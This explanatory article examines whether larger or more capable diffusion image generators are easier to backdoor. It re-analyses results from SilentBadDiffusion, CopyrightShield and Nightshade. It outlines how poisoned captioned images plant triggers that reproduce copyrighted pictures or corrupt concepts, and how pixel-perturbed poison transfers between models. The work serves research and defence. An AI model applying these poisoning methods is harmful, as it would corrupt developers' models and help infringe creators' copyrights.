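# Are larger and more capable diffusion models easier to backdoor?

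## What a backdoor in an image generator is, and what makes a model larger or stronger

A text-to-image diffusion model turns a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. It learns to do this from a large collection of captioned images, which developers mostly gather from open sources. Nobody checks every image, so an outsider may be able to add examples that change what the model later draws. A backdoor is a change that stays hidden until a particular word or pattern appears in the input. Researchers have planted backdoors in many image generators, and one claim from 2024 is that more advanced generators are easier to backdoor. Both "advanced" and "easier" can mean several things, and whether the claim is true may depend on which meanings are used.

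### How the model makes a picture

Most current systems follow a design that Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) used in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* to reduce the computation needed for training. An image encoder compresses a picture into a much smaller grid of numbers, called the latent, and a decoder turns a latent back into a picture. A text encoder turns the prompt into a series of vectors. To generate an image, the denoiser starts with a latent of random noise, then repeatedly estimates the noise and removes some of it. The decoder turns the result into a picture. The text guides every step, usually through cross-attention, which matches each location in the image representation against the text vectors and adds information from the relevant ones (*Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*, 2026).

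Training goes in the opposite direction. Take an image $x$ with its caption $y$, and compress the image to a latent $z$. Pick a step $t$ at random between 1 and some maximum $T$ (often 1,000), draw random noise $\epsilon$, and mix the two. In the standard scheme, which Truong, Dang and Le (2024), in *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models*, set out in their survey, the mixture is

$$z_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, z + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

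where $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as $t$ grows. A small $t$ leaves the picture almost intact and $t=T$ leaves only noise. The denoiser receives the mixture, the step number and the encoded caption, and has to guess the noise. Its loss, the error that training pushes down, is

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{x,y,\epsilon,t}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau(y)) \rVert^2\,\right]$$

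Here $\epsilon_\theta$ is the denoiser, $\theta$ is its weights, and $\tau(y)$ is the text encoder's output for the caption. The double bars with the square give the squared distance between the true and guessed noise, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over captioned images, noise draws and steps. Rombach and colleagues trained the text encoder together with the denoiser. Stable Diffusion, the family of open models based on their work, uses a frozen, pretrained text encoder, so poison in the ordinary training data can alter only the denoiser.

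Some newer models use a variant called rectified flow, which mixes image and noise along a straight line, $z_t = (1-t)z + t\epsilon$ with $t$ between 0 and 1, and trains the network to predict the direction of that line. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Kulal and colleagues, 2024), the paper behind Stable Diffusion 3, uses this method and shows that the resulting loss is the noise-prediction loss above with different weights on the steps.

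The average is the part of the formula that matters most for poisoning. A picture of a cat captioned "dog" has the same weight in it as a correctly captioned picture and affects $\theta$ in the same way, so the attacker doesn't need a flaw in anyone's code.

Developers train models in stages. Pretraining starts from random weights and uses the whole broad collection. In *SDXL*, Podell, English and colleagues (2023) describe training Stable Diffusion XL at the company Stability AI for 600,000 steps on 2,048 images each at 256 by 256 pixels, or about 1.2 billion image viewings, and then for another 200,000 steps at 512 by 512. The second stage is continued training, in which a developer trains an already trained model further with the same loss on broad data. Fine-tuning is normally a shorter run on a narrower set, such as pictures in one style, but the term is used loosely. Podell and colleagues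 call their last stage, which uses larger images of varied shapes, fine-tuning, although it is still part of building the base model.

The same number of poisoned images usually makes up a much larger share of a fine-tuning set than of a pretraining set. A hundred poisoned images are one in ten million in a pretraining set of a billion, but one in ten in a fine-tuning set of a thousand.

### Poison, triggers and who the attacker is

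A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears when a trigger is present, while the model otherwise acts normally. *BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that covers nine attacks, uses essentially this definition. The trigger can be a word or phrase in the prompt, or a pattern in the starting noise. Depending on the attack, it can produce one fixed image, a patch on top of an otherwise normal picture, an extra object, a swapped object or a change of style. Data poisoning, which means changing a model's behaviour by adding crafted examples to its training data, is one way to plant a backdoor, but it is often used without planting one.

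Truong and colleagues see two openings for attackers: open data collections that may contain poisoned examples, and public platforms where anyone can upload a manipulated model. Wei, Yuan and colleagues (2025) identify the same two in *Responsible Diffusion*. When asking about size, it helps to split the manipulated models into two groups by how the attacker made them, which gives three attacker positions in total.

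- **Adding data only.** The attacker puts captioned images where a developer will collect them and touches nothing else. The developer chooses the model, the loss and the length of training.
- **Controlling the training.** The attacker runs the training and publishes the result. This allows a rewritten loss. In the general form that Lin and colleagues give, some terms reward the attacker's chosen output whenever the trigger is present, another keeps the output on clean inputs close to that of the original model, and the attacker sets the balance between them.
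- **Editing the weights.** The attacker takes a finished model and changes selected weights directly, without running the usual training on captioned images.

Results from one attacker position are weak evidence about the others. The 2024 claim concerns attackers who can tamper only with the training data, and their success depends on what the model learns from a mixture they barely influence. An attacker who controls the training can continue until the model learns the backdoor, whether the model is small or large, so a success rate near 100% on a large model is weak evidence that its size helped. The poisoning ratio, which is the share of poisoned examples in the training data, does not apply to weight editing.

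Some poisoning studies use no secret trigger. They corrupt an ordinary word: the attacker supplies cat pictures with "dog" in the caption, and afterwards anyone who asks for a dog may get a cat. By the definition above this is no backdoor, because the model misbehaves on everyday prompts and the first user who wants a dog will notice. (The object-swapping attacks in *BackdoorDM* look similar but do keep the secret. There the prompt has to contain the trigger as well as "dog" before the cat appears.)

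Studies that poison ordinary words such as "dog" are still relevant, because the denoiser learns nearly the same thing in both cases. It learns to associate text with pictures that did not go with that text before, from examples alone and through the same loss. If larger denoisers learn such associations from fewer examples, the effect should appear for "dog" much as it would for a nonsense word. I expect the direction of a size effect to carry over better than the specific numbers. The many correctly captioned pictures of dogs counteract the poison, whereas a rare trigger phrase has almost no such pictures, so a study of ordinary words probably overstates how many poisoned examples a true backdoor needs.

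### What "stronger" can mean

A larger model, in the simplest sense, has more parameters, the adjustable numbers inside its networks. The size depends on which network you count. The denoiser is the natural choice because it is the part that training changes, but in several systems the text encoder is as large or larger.

The table gives both. The figures for Stable Diffusion 1.x, 2.x and XL come from Podell and colleagues, except the count for the small text encoder of 1.x, which comes from *Stable Diffusion*, a Hugging Face notebook. For Stable Diffusion 3, the upper figure comes from Esser and colleagues and the lower one from *oboro* (2025), a paper on a different image model that also reviews the Stable Diffusion series. DeepFloyd, a team that worked with Stability AI, lists three sizes of its model IF. The last row comes from the model card for Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 [dev]*.

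| Model | Denoiser parameters | Text encoder parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.x | 860 million | 123 million (CLIP ViT-L) |
| Stable Diffusion 2.x | 865 million | OpenCLIP ViT-H, no count given |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 2.6 billion | 817 million (two encoders together) |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 800 million to 8 billion | 4.7 billion (T5-XXL), plus two CLIP encoders |
| DeepFloyd IF, base stage | 400 million, 900 million or 4.3 billion | T5-XXL, as in Stable Diffusion 3 |
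| FLUX.1 [dev] | 12 billion | – |

The denoiser grew by less than 1% between Stable Diffusion 1.x and 2.x, so its size can hardly explain differences between those versions. The row for IF covers only the network that generates the initial image of 64 by 64 pixels. Separate networks of 450 million to 1.2 billion parameters then upscale that image. All of IF's stages work directly on pixels rather than latents.

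Evidence on how much a large text encoder contributes is mixed. Esser and colleagues switched off T5-XXL in their finished model and asked people to compare images made with and without it. The reduced version won 50% of comparisons on looks, 46% on following the prompt and 38% on rendering written words, so the encoder's 4.7 billion parameters made little difference for most purposes. In Google's earlier model Imagen, however, a larger language model improved the pictures more than work on the diffusion model did, according to The Decoder's *DeepFloyd IF is a crazy good text to image model*.

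A model can also be stronger because it trained for longer. Esser and colleagues trained denoisers of several sizes for 500,000 steps each and tracked the loss on images outside the training set. The loss fell smoothly with both size and number of steps, so a small denoiser late in training can match a larger one early on. Released models seldom let us separate the effects of size and training length this cleanly, though the IF series comes fairly close. Its 400-million, 900-million and 4.3-billion-parameter versions trained for 2.5, 3.0 and 2.42 million steps, with similar numbers of images per step. They scored 8.86, 8.06 and 6.66 on FID, a measure of how far generated images differ statistically from real ones (lower is better), so the largest version did best despite training for the fewest steps.

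The amount and quality of training data also matter. The model card published under Stability AI's *DeepFloyd License Agreement* lists 1.2 billion captioned images for the 900-million-parameter version of IF. Its 3 million training steps of 3,200 images each would amount to roughly eight passes over that collection. *oboro* notes that the makers of Stable Diffusion 3 have not disclosed its dataset. Data quality alone can improve a model substantially. Esser and colleagues trained two denoisers of equal size for 250,000 steps, one on the original captions and one on a mixture in which a vision-language model had written half the captions. On GenEval, which tests whether a picture contains the right objects in the right number, colour and position, the denoiser trained on the mixture scored 50% overall, compared with 43% for the other.

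When people call a model advanced, they often mean that it scores well on benchmarks. On GenEval, Esser and colleagues report 0.43 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 0.50 for 2.1, 0.55 for XL and 0.61 for the largest IF. Their own 2-billion-parameter denoiser scored 0.62, slightly higher than IF, with less than half as many parameters. Part of the progress in prompt following may come from changes to the text encoder. *Generative Models* (2026) attributes Stable Diffusion 1.x's trouble with complex spatial arrangements to its reliance on CLIP alone.

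Models can also rank differently depending on the measure. When Podell and colleagues had users choose among outputs from four systems, version 1.5 took 7.9% of the votes and version 2.1 took 6.7%, the reverse of their order on GenEval. The SDXL base model took 36.9% and SDXL with an added refinement network took 48.4%, but FID and CLIP scores did not reflect this lead (CLIP scores rate how well a picture matches its prompt). A claim that attacks get easier "as models improve" therefore needs to state how improvement is measured, particularly when versions 1.5 and 2.1 are two of the data points.

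Released models are also hard to compare because developers tend to change several things at once. From Stable Diffusion 2.x to XL, the denoiser tripled in size, the text encoders changed, and Stability AI trained a new image encoder and decoder. *Image Generation Models* (2026) reports that the big laboratories have shared fewer details about their systems, so outside researchers mostly have to use open models.

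### When one model is "easier" to backdoor than another

The most common way to compare how easily two models can be backdoored is to give both the same poisoned examples and the same training, then measure the attack success rate, which is how often the trigger produces the intended picture. Researchers can also compare how many poisoned examples each model needs to reach a set success rate, or how long each must train before the backdoor appears. Lin and colleagues record the attack's running time, the number of poisoned examples and the poisoning ratio. Persistence is a separate measure of whether the backdoor survives further training on clean data.

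A fixed number of poisoned images makes up a smaller share of a larger dataset. Fifty poisoned images are 0.5% of ten thousand images but 0.005% of a million. If a larger model is trained on a larger dataset, it may need more poisoned images than a small model but a lower poisoning ratio.

Success rates can also be affected by how well a model draws. Lin and colleagues use image classifiers and the multimodal model GPT-4o to judge whether an output shows the attacker's target. A model that draws better will tend to draw the target more recognisably, so it could score higher even if it had learned the link between the trigger and the target no better.

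An invented example shows how two of these measures can conflict. Suppose a small and a large model each train on the same 10,000 images, 100 of them poisoned. The small model first produces the target after three passes over the data, but its success rate levels off at 55%. The large model doesn't produce the target until the eighth pass, then reaches a 90% success rate by the twentieth. If the developer stops after five passes, only the small model has a backdoor. The small model is therefore easier to backdoor when measured by training time, but the large one is easier when measured by success rate after twenty passes.

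## Five versions of Stable Diffusion under the same attack

Wang, Shen and colleagues made this claim in their 2024 ICML paper, *The Stronger the Diffusion Model, the Easier the Backdoor*. They designed SilentBadDiffusion, an attack that only adds training data, and ran it on versions 1.1 to 1.5 of Stable Diffusion. Each version up to 1.4 reproduced the attacker's chosen picture more often than the one before, while 1.5 did so slightly less often than 1.4.

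### How SilentBadDiffusion works

The attacker wants the model to reproduce a copyrighted picture on request without putting that picture in the training data, because a developer who screens the data for protected works would find a straight copy. The attacker splits the picture into its visible elements, such as a creature's antennae or tail, and gives each element a short descriptive phrase. For each element, the attacker generates several new pictures that show it in other surroundings, each with a caption containing the phrase. The attacker then uses a copy detector to remove any new picture that resembles the original too closely.

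The developer trains on these pictures along with clean ones, and the denoiser learns which element each phrase describes. None of the poisoned pictures shows all the elements together. The trigger is a prompt that lists all the phrases, and the attack works if the model assembles the elements into something close to the protected picture. Wang and colleagues expected models that are better at combining concepts to be better at assembling the picture too, hence their title.

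Success has two parts. Let $x^*$ be the protected picture, $y^*$ the trigger prompt, $\tilde M$ the model after training, $D$ the clean images and $P$ the poisoned ones. $F$ is a similarity score between two images. The attacker needs

$$F(\tilde M(y^*),\, x^*) > \delta \qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_{x \in P} F(x, x^*) < \max_{x \in D} F(x, x^*) - \gamma$$

The inequality on the left requires the output to look like the protected picture. The one on the right requires every poisoned image to look less like it than the closest clean image does, by a margin $\gamma$ of 0.02. (The published formula takes the left-hand maximum over clean and poisoned images together, which no dataset could satisfy. The accompanying text makes the intended meaning clear.)

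Wang and colleagues use SSCD, a neural network for detecting copied images, as $F$ and set $\delta$ to 0.5. In a check on 400 Pokémon pictures, the most similar clean image scored 0.486 on average and the most similar poisoned image 0.443, so the poison resembled the target less than other Pokémon did. But the threshold is close to the 0.486 average for clean images, so a modest difference in how well two models generate images could push many images across it.

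They also scored a pair of images from Getty Images' lawsuit against Stability AI, one generated and one copyrighted. The pair scored 0.47, which they take as support for their threshold. But that is below the threshold of 0.5, so the generated image would not count as infringing. The copyright infringement rate (CIR), the share of images from the trigger prompt that score above 0.5, is best read as a rate of close resemblance, not of legal infringement.

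### Two scenarios and three amounts of poison

In one scenario, a developer fine-tunes the model on 833 captioned pictures to draw Pokémon, and the attacker's target is a Pokémon that the developer deliberately left out. The other scenario simulates continued training on LAION, the collection of web images used to train Stable Diffusion. Its targets are pictures made by users of Midjourney, a commercial image generator. Wang and colleagues used only 3,000 clean LAION images, so the run is closer to fine-tuning than to the continued training that produced the later versions of Stable Diffusion.

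They attacked 20 target pictures in each scenario, with six poisoned images for every descriptive phrase, so a target with seven phrases would have 42. Training ran for 100 epochs, or passes over the data, using a standard public recipe. At the end, they generated 100 images from the trigger prompt to calculate the CIR. They also generated nine images at the start of every epoch to find the first-attack epoch (FAE), the first epoch at which an image scored above 0.5. A lower FAE means an easier attack.

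For version 1.4, the averages at three poisoning ratios were:

| Poisoning ratio | CIR, Pokémon | CIR, Midjourney | FAE, Pokémon | FAE, Midjourney |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.14% | 17.14% | 61.36 | 49.62 |
| 10% | 32.85% | 47.61% | 51.06 | 35.57 |
| 15% | 37.28% | 55.24% | 44.53 | 32.08 |

Raising the poisoning rate from 5% to 10% increased the CIR by 24 points on Pokémon and 30 points on Midjourney images. Raising it from 10% to 15% added only 4 and 8 points, respectively.

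The poison does seem to be responsible for the model reproducing the target. In one example from Wang and colleagues, the original version 1.4 failed to reproduce the target from the trigger prompt, and it still failed when they used a method that searches for prompts leading to a given picture. On ordinary prompts, models trained on poisoned data had FID and CLIP scores similar to those of models trained on clean data.

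The paper acknowledges that the attack has a practical weakness, because the attacker has to supply captions as well as images. LAION distributes links to images, so someone who controls a linked address can replace the picture there, but can't change captions that a developer has already downloaded.

### The version comparison

At a poisoning ratio of 10%, the five versions gave these results:

| Version | CIR, Pokémon | CIR, Midjourney | FAE, Pokémon | FAE, Midjourney |
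|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 8.57% | 18.14% | 76.51 | 57.61 |
| 1.2 | 13.43% | 32.52% | 53.44 | 50.68 |
| 1.3 | 30.95% | 44.62% | 51.48 | 41.55 |
| 1.4 | 32.85% | 47.61% | 51.06 | 35.57 |
| 1.5 | 31.43% | 45.47% | 51.92 | 44.12 |

From version 1.1 to version 1.4, the CIR almost quadruples on Pokémon and rises by a factor of 2.6 on Midjourney images. Version 1.1 at a 10% poisoning ratio has about the same CIR as version 1.4 at 5% (8.57% against 9.14% on Pokémon, 18.14% against 17.14% on Midjourney images), so the attacker needs roughly twice the poisoning ratio on the older version for a similar CIR.

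Size cannot explain any of this, because it did not vary across the five versions. CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-3 Model Card*, from the research group that released versions 1.1 to 1.4, describes a single design for all four. The group's readme, mirrored on the code-hosting site GitLink, likewise defines "v1" as one configuration. For version 1.5, ferrotorch's *sd-v1-5-unet*, a third-party conversion of the weights, lists the same 860 million parameters for the denoiser as in the rest of the series. The paper is therefore not evidence that larger diffusion models are easier to backdoor.

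The versions did differ in their training. The training history of versions 1.1 to 1.4 comes from CompVis, and that of 1.5 comes from Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*. Each total in the fourth column adds a version's own training to that of the earlier versions it was built from.

| Version | Parent | Training added to the parent | Total steps | Captions blanked at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
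| 1.1 | none | 237,000 steps at 256×256 on English LAION images, then 194,000 at 512×512 on high-resolution images | 431,000 | none |
| 1.2 | 1.1 | 515,000 steps at 512×512 on "improved aesthetics" | 946,000 | none |
| 1.3 | 1.2 | 195,000 steps on the same data as 1.2 | 1,141,000 | 10% |
| 1.4 | 1.2 | 225,000 steps on "aesthetics v2 5+" | 1,171,000 | 10% |
| 1.5 | 1.2 | 595,000 steps on the same data as 1.4 | 1,541,000 | 10% |

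Both "aesthetics" sets are subsets of LAION. For "improved aesthetics", the developers kept images that were originally at least 512 pixels on each side, were rated attractive by a scoring model, and probably had no watermark. The Hugging Face overview card *Stable Diffusion* lists version 1.4 twice, once with 195,000 steps and once with 225,000. The table follows the more detailed card.

Wang and colleagues describe the rising rates as a progression in which each version trained further on the basis of its precursor. The family tree is flatter than that suggests. Version 1.2 continues 1.1, but 1.3, 1.4 and 1.5 are siblings that all start from 1.2. (They do mention that 1.5 starts from 1.2, as 1.3 does.)

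Versions 1.4 and 1.5 are the closest comparison in the table. Both were trained from version 1.2 on the same dataset, with the same blanking of captions, and the only difference their model cards list is that 1.5 trained for 370,000 steps longer than 1.4. The attack was less effective on 1.5, which is the opposite of what we would expect if longer training made the attack easier. The CIR for 1.5 was 1.4 points lower on Pokémon and 2.1 points lower on Midjourney images, and the first success came later in both scenarios.

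Versions 1.1 and 1.2 differ in more ways. Version 1.2 trained for more than twice as many steps in total, on images filtered to be more attractive, and with far more training at 512 by 512 pixels. Any of these differences could have raised the CIR. The filter might help explain why the CIR rose by 14 points on Midjourney pictures, which tend to be polished, and by only 5 on Pokémon, but this is a guess that would take separate training runs to check.

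### How much could be chance

Each rate in the version table is an average over 20 target pictures, and some are surely easier to reassemble than others. A different 20 would have given a different average. The published tables don't report this spread, but one can calculate an upper limit for it.

Every target has its own success rate between 0 and 1. If the average over all possible targets is $p$, the variance between targets can't exceed $p(1-p)$. It reaches that limit when the attack works on every image for some targets and on none for the rest. The standard error of an average over $n$ independently drawn targets is therefore at most

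$$\text{SE} \le \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With $p = 0.33$ and $n = 20$ this gives 0.105, or 10.5 percentage points. Generating 100 images per target does little to reduce it, because all 100 come from the same attack on the same picture. (The published rates don't quite fit 20 targets of 100 images each, since 8.57% of 2,000 images would be 171.4 images. They all fit 21 targets, allowing for some inconsistent rounding. One extra target would lower the standard error by about a quarter of a point.)

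The averages for versions 1.3, 1.4 and 1.5 are within 2 points of each other on Pokémon and within 3 on Midjourney images. Each average is uncertain by up to 10 or 11 points, so their order means very little. The order is the same in both scenarios, which is slight evidence of a real difference, but three equally vulnerable models would rank the same way twice by chance one time in six.

The gap between versions 1.1 and 1.4 is better supported. The standard error of a difference between two averages is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. The gap is 24.3 points on Pokémon, with a worst-case standard error of 12.2, and 29.5 points on Midjourney images, with a worst-case standard error of 14.1. Each gap is about two standard errors, which is borderline on its own. If the two sets of targets are independent, averaging the two scenarios gives a gap of 26.9 points with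 a standard error of 9.3, or nearly three standard errors.

This calculation treats each version as if it faced its own random set of targets. Wang and colleagues kept the setting of their earlier experiment, so all five versions probably faced the same pictures. That would make the comparison more precise, because a picture that is hard for every version lowers all the averages together. If the attack either always works or always fails for a given target and version, and works on 1.4 for every target where it works on 1.1, the Pokémon gap rises to 2.5 standard errors. If it also works on 1.4 for every target where it works on 1.5, the difference between those two is still only about half a standard error. Success rates for each target would show how much using the same pictures helps.

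So version 1.1 is very probably harder to attack in this way than 1.4. The 17.5-point jump on Pokémon from 1.2 to 1.3 is less certain, because it is only 1.4 standard errors in the unpaired calculation.

The FAE figures add less independent support than they seem to. If each image has an 8.57% chance of success, a batch of nine has a 55% chance of containing at least one success. At 32.85% per image, that chance rises to 97%. A model with a low CIR will therefore tend to produce its first success later, even if it learned the poisoned phrases just as early.

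Testing more targets would narrow these margins but would not add models. The paper's title is a general statement about diffusion models, but the sample for testing it is five closely related checkpoints, three of which are indistinguishable.

### Blank captions and the jump at version 1.3

One change in the training histories coincides with the Pokémon jump. From version 1.3 on, the developers blanked the caption of one training example in ten, so that the denoiser also learned to work without a prompt. They did this to improve a technique called classifier-free guidance. At every step of generation, the software runs the denoiser once with the prompt and once with an empty one, then exaggerates the difference:

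$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \varnothing) + s\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau(y)) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \varnothing)\big]$$

Here $\varnothing$ is the encoded empty prompt and $s$ is the guidance scale. A scale of 1 gives the ordinary prediction, and higher values make the image follow the prompt more closely. The sample code from CompVis uses 7.5, which gives 7.5 times the prediction with the prompt minus 6.5 times the prediction without it. Any error in the prediction without the prompt is therefore multiplied by 6.5. Versions 1.1 and 1.2 were not deliberately trained on empty prompts, so their guided images may well be less faithful to a long list of phrases such as the trigger prompt.

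This explanation is a conjecture from the model cards, and Wang and colleagues don't isolate the effect of blanked captions. But it fits the results fairly well. The three versions trained with blanked captions have similar rates, 31% to 33% on Pokémon and 45% to 48% on Midjourney images, and the two trained without them have lower rates. It would also explain why the extra training in 1.5 doesn't raise the rate further, since 1.3 and 1.4 were already trained with blanked captions.

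If the conjecture is right, version 1.2 might learn the poisoned data about as readily as 1.3 but be worse at reproducing it. Version 1.3 would then be "easier to backdoor" only in the sense that it is better at generating what it has learned, an improvement users would also notice on harmless prompts. The Pokémon FAE is consistent with this, since it barely changes between the two versions (53.44 and 51.48) while the CIR more than doubles.

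The Midjourney results fit this explanation less well. From version 1.2 to 1.3, the CIR rises by 12 points and the FAE falls by nine epochs, but the CIR had already risen by 14 points from 1.1 to 1.2. Blank captions can't explain that earlier rise, because neither version was trained with them. Version 1.3 also had 195,000 more steps of ordinary training than 1.2, which may have made it easier to backdoor.

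Two experiments would separate these causes. Researchers could generate images from the poisoned versions 1.2 and 1.3 with the guidance scale set to 1, which removes the prediction for the empty prompt from the formula. If the gap closed, guidance would be the likely cause. They could also train version 1.2 for another 195,000 steps with all captions intact, then attack it to measure the effect of the extra training alone.

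### Which version is the strongest

The paper's argument requires a ranking of the five versions by capability that doesn't depend on the attack's results. Wang and colleagues cite a 2022 evaluation by Liang and colleagues for the claims that more sophisticated diffusion models follow instructions better and that version 1.5 is marginally less comprehensive than 1.4. But that work, *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, is about systems that produce text, so it can't be used to rank versions of Stable Diffusion.

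They may have meant to cite its counterpart for image generators, HEIM, which Lee and colleagues published in 2023. The citation as given does not support placing 1.5 below 1.4, and whether HEIM does is an open question. If it does, a mistaken reference would be a minor error.

Whether version 1.4 or 1.5 ranks as the strongest affects the conclusion. If it is 1.4, the results follow the ranking perfectly. But according to the overview card *Stable Diffusion*, which covers versions 1.1 to 1.4, higher versions trained for longer and are therefore usually better. Extending that rule to 1.5 would make it the strongest of the five, and then the strongest model was not the easiest to attack. The differences are so small that this exception wouldn't refute the hypothesis, but a match with a ranking based on the wrong source doesn't confirm it either.

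In its model card, CompVis reports evaluating image generation for versions 1.1 to 1.4, using 10,000 COCO captions and eight guidance scales, and describes the results as showing the relative improvements of the checkpoints. This is reasonable evidence that the later versions are generally better, but it doesn't settle whether they are better at combining concepts, the ability that the attack supposedly exploits. In the same card, CompVis gives "a red cube on top of a blue sphere" as an example of the kind of prompt the model handles poorly.

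### CopyrightShield and a second run of the attack

In *CopyrightShield*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2024) developed a defence against SilentBadDiffusion and had to repeat the attack to test it. Their results without the defence are a partial replication by a different team.

The defence uses data attribution to trace an infringing output to the training images that contributed most to it. This technique uses gradients to estimate how much each training example moved the model towards a given result. Guo and colleagues compare only the regions of the picture that match the trigger phrases, because they found that the model memorises where a feature appears as well as what it looks like. They then retrain the model with an extra loss penalty that weakens the association between the suspicious captions and images.

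At a 10% poisoning ratio on Pokémon, 77% of the images that the method flagged were poisoned, and it found 60% of all the poisoned images. In the Midjourney scenario the figures were 88% and 57%. So roughly four in ten poisoned images got through detection, and the defence still cut the success rate by more than half at every ratio:

| Scenario and ratio | CIR, no defence | FAE, no defence | CIR, CopyrightShield | FAE, CopyrightShield |
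|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokémon, 5% | 59.3% | 54.68 | 25.2% | 91.42 |
| Pokémon, 10% | 65.0% | 50.15 | 30.5% | 85.93 |
| Pokémon, 15% | 67.5% | 47.31 | 32.6% | 84.39 |
| Midjourney, 5% | 46.5% | 44.48 | 16.9% | 100 |
| Midjourney, 10% | 51.9% | 31.28 | 21.7% | 86.42 |
| Midjourney, 15% | 54.4% | 29.34 | 24.4% | 81.76 |

An FAE of 100 means the attack had not succeeded by the end of training. Two existing backdoor defences, T2IShield and TERD, helped less, reducing the CIR on Pokémon at 10% to 49.7% and 45.2%.

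The method takes the infringing image and its trigger phrases as inputs, which limits its practical use. It suits a developer who has already seen the model produce something suspicious and wants to find the cause, but it is less useful for screening a dataset in advance.

The column without a defence is the most relevant to the question of strength. Using version 1.4 and the same Pokémon collection, Guo and colleagues got a CIR of 65.0% at 10% poison and 59.3% at 5%, compared with 32.85% and 9.14% for Wang and colleagues. With 20 targets in each study, the difference is about two worst-case standard errors at 10% and nearly four at 5%, so luck with the targets is unlikely to explain all of it.

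Guo and colleagues trained with a learning rate of 0.00001 and batches of 8 images, while the other team used 0.00005 and 16. Guo and colleagues also say that when an attack failed within 100 epochs, they calculated the CIR from the best model up to that point, which would raise the average (although their supplement describes using the final model). Whatever the cause, the two teams' Pokémon rates at 10% poison differed by 32 points, more than the 24 points between versions 1.1 and 1.4. Success rates for this attack are therefore a poor basis for comparing models unless they come from the same study and the same training settings.

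The Midjourney results agree more closely at the higher poison ratios, with 51.9% against 47.61% at 10% and 54.4% against 55.24% at 15%, even though Guo and colleagues took their clean images from a different web collection, COYO-700M.

They also ran their defence on all five versions at 10% poison and concluded that it works better on more capable models. They reason that a model that learns more readily also responds more readily to the penalty. If so, the same property could help the attacker before the poison is found and the developer afterwards. But the result may be partly an artefact, because the attack's success rate has further to fall on models where it starts higher.

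Guo and colleagues cite the same 2022 evaluation of language models for their premise that more advanced models are more susceptible, so their paper adds no independent ranking of the five versions. It also does not vary the size of the denoiser, because they used only Stable Diffusion 1.x to match the original attack.

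## Poisoned training data tested on models of different sizes

The five versions of Stable Diffusion 1.x are all the same size, so testing the effect of size requires separately developed models. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) tested one attack on four such models, including Stable Diffusion 2 and Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), whose denoisers have 865 million and 2.6 billion parameters, and found no consistent effect of size. Two smaller comparisons from 2025 don't show one either, but both have problems that make them hard to interpret.

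Nightshade is not strictly a backdoor, because it has no secret trigger. It corrupts an ordinary word such as "dog" so that the model generates something else, such as a cat.

### Four models and a simple mislabelling attack

Shan and colleagues trained one of their four models, a latent diffusion model called LD-CC, from scratch on 1 million captioned images from the public Conceptual Captions dataset. The other three, Stable Diffusion 2, SDXL and DeepFloyd IF, were already trained. The team trained each of these further on 100,000 captioned images from LAION (the paper's appendix gives 50,000), with poisoned data mixed in.

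They attacked 121 concepts, 91 everyday objects and 30 art styles. After each attack, they generated 1,000 images of the poisoned concept and had a CLIP-based classifier label them. An image counted as a successful attack if the classifier assigned it to any concept other than the one in the prompt. They also asked 185 people to rate how accurately the prompt described the image.

This success rate doesn't favour models that draw well, unlike those in most backdoor studies. The attack succeeds whenever the model fails to draw a dog, so a garbled picture counts as much as a perfect cat. Even the clean models failed up to 8% of the time. If anything, the measure should make weak models look slightly easier to attack.

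The simple version of the attack pairs pictures of cats with captions about dogs. On LD-CC, the success rate with 500 such pairs was 77% as measured by the classifier and 82% by human judgement. With 1,000 pairs, these rates rose to 92% and 98%. On the three pretrained models, the success rate was about 85% with 750 pairs and more than 90% with 1,000.

The pretrained models therefore needed somewhat more poisoned images and a much higher poisoning ratio, because 750 images are about 0.75% of an update set of 100,000, while 500 are 0.05% of LD-CC's million. Model size probably doesn't explain either difference. The pretrained models had already been trained on an average of 986,000 clean images related to each concept, compared with 2,260 for LD-CC, so the poison had to override far more clean training. Shan and colleagues describe the three pretrained models together, so their results for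 the simple attack can't be used to rank those models.

### Making the poison with one model and using it on another

A developer can catch the simple attack by checking whether captions match pictures. The optimised attack, called Nightshade, avoids a visible mismatch. It starts with a real picture of a dog and an accurate caption, then changes the pixels slightly so that a model's image encoder represents the picture much as it would represent a cat. A person still sees a dog, but the model being trained receives something close to an encoded cat with a caption about a dog.

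The attack also makes the poisoned examples more consistent with one another. Ordinary pictures of dogs vary in pose, background and caption, so their effects on the weights partly cancel out. Nightshade uses captions that focus on the target word and steers all the pictures towards typical images of the destination concept. About 50 poisoned images were enough for a success rate of 70% to 80%, and 200 gave more than 84% on every model when the attacker had a copy of that model.

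An attacker may not have that copy. To test this, Shan and colleagues made poison with each of the four models and used it on all four, with 200 poisoned images each time. The classifier gave these success rates:

| Poison made with | LD-CC attacked | Stable Diffusion 2 attacked | SDXL attacked | DeepFloyd IF attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LD-CC | 96% | 76% | 72% | 79% |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 87% | 87% | 78% | 86% |
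| SDXL | 90% | 85% | 91% | 90% |
| DeepFloyd IF | 87% | 81% | 80% | 90% |
| *Average without the model's own poison* | *88.0%* | *80.7%* | *76.7%* | *85.0%* |

When the poison was made with the attacked model itself, LD-CC had the highest rate, 96%, and the three pretrained models had rates of 87%, 91% and 90%. If each rate is an average over all 121 concepts, the worst-case formula used above for SilentBadDiffusion gives a standard error of about 4 points for the difference between Stable Diffusion 2 and SDXL, so the 4-point gap between them could easily be due to chance.

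Attacks using poisoned data made with each of the other three models succeeded less often on SDXL than on any other model, at rates of 72%, 78% and 80%.

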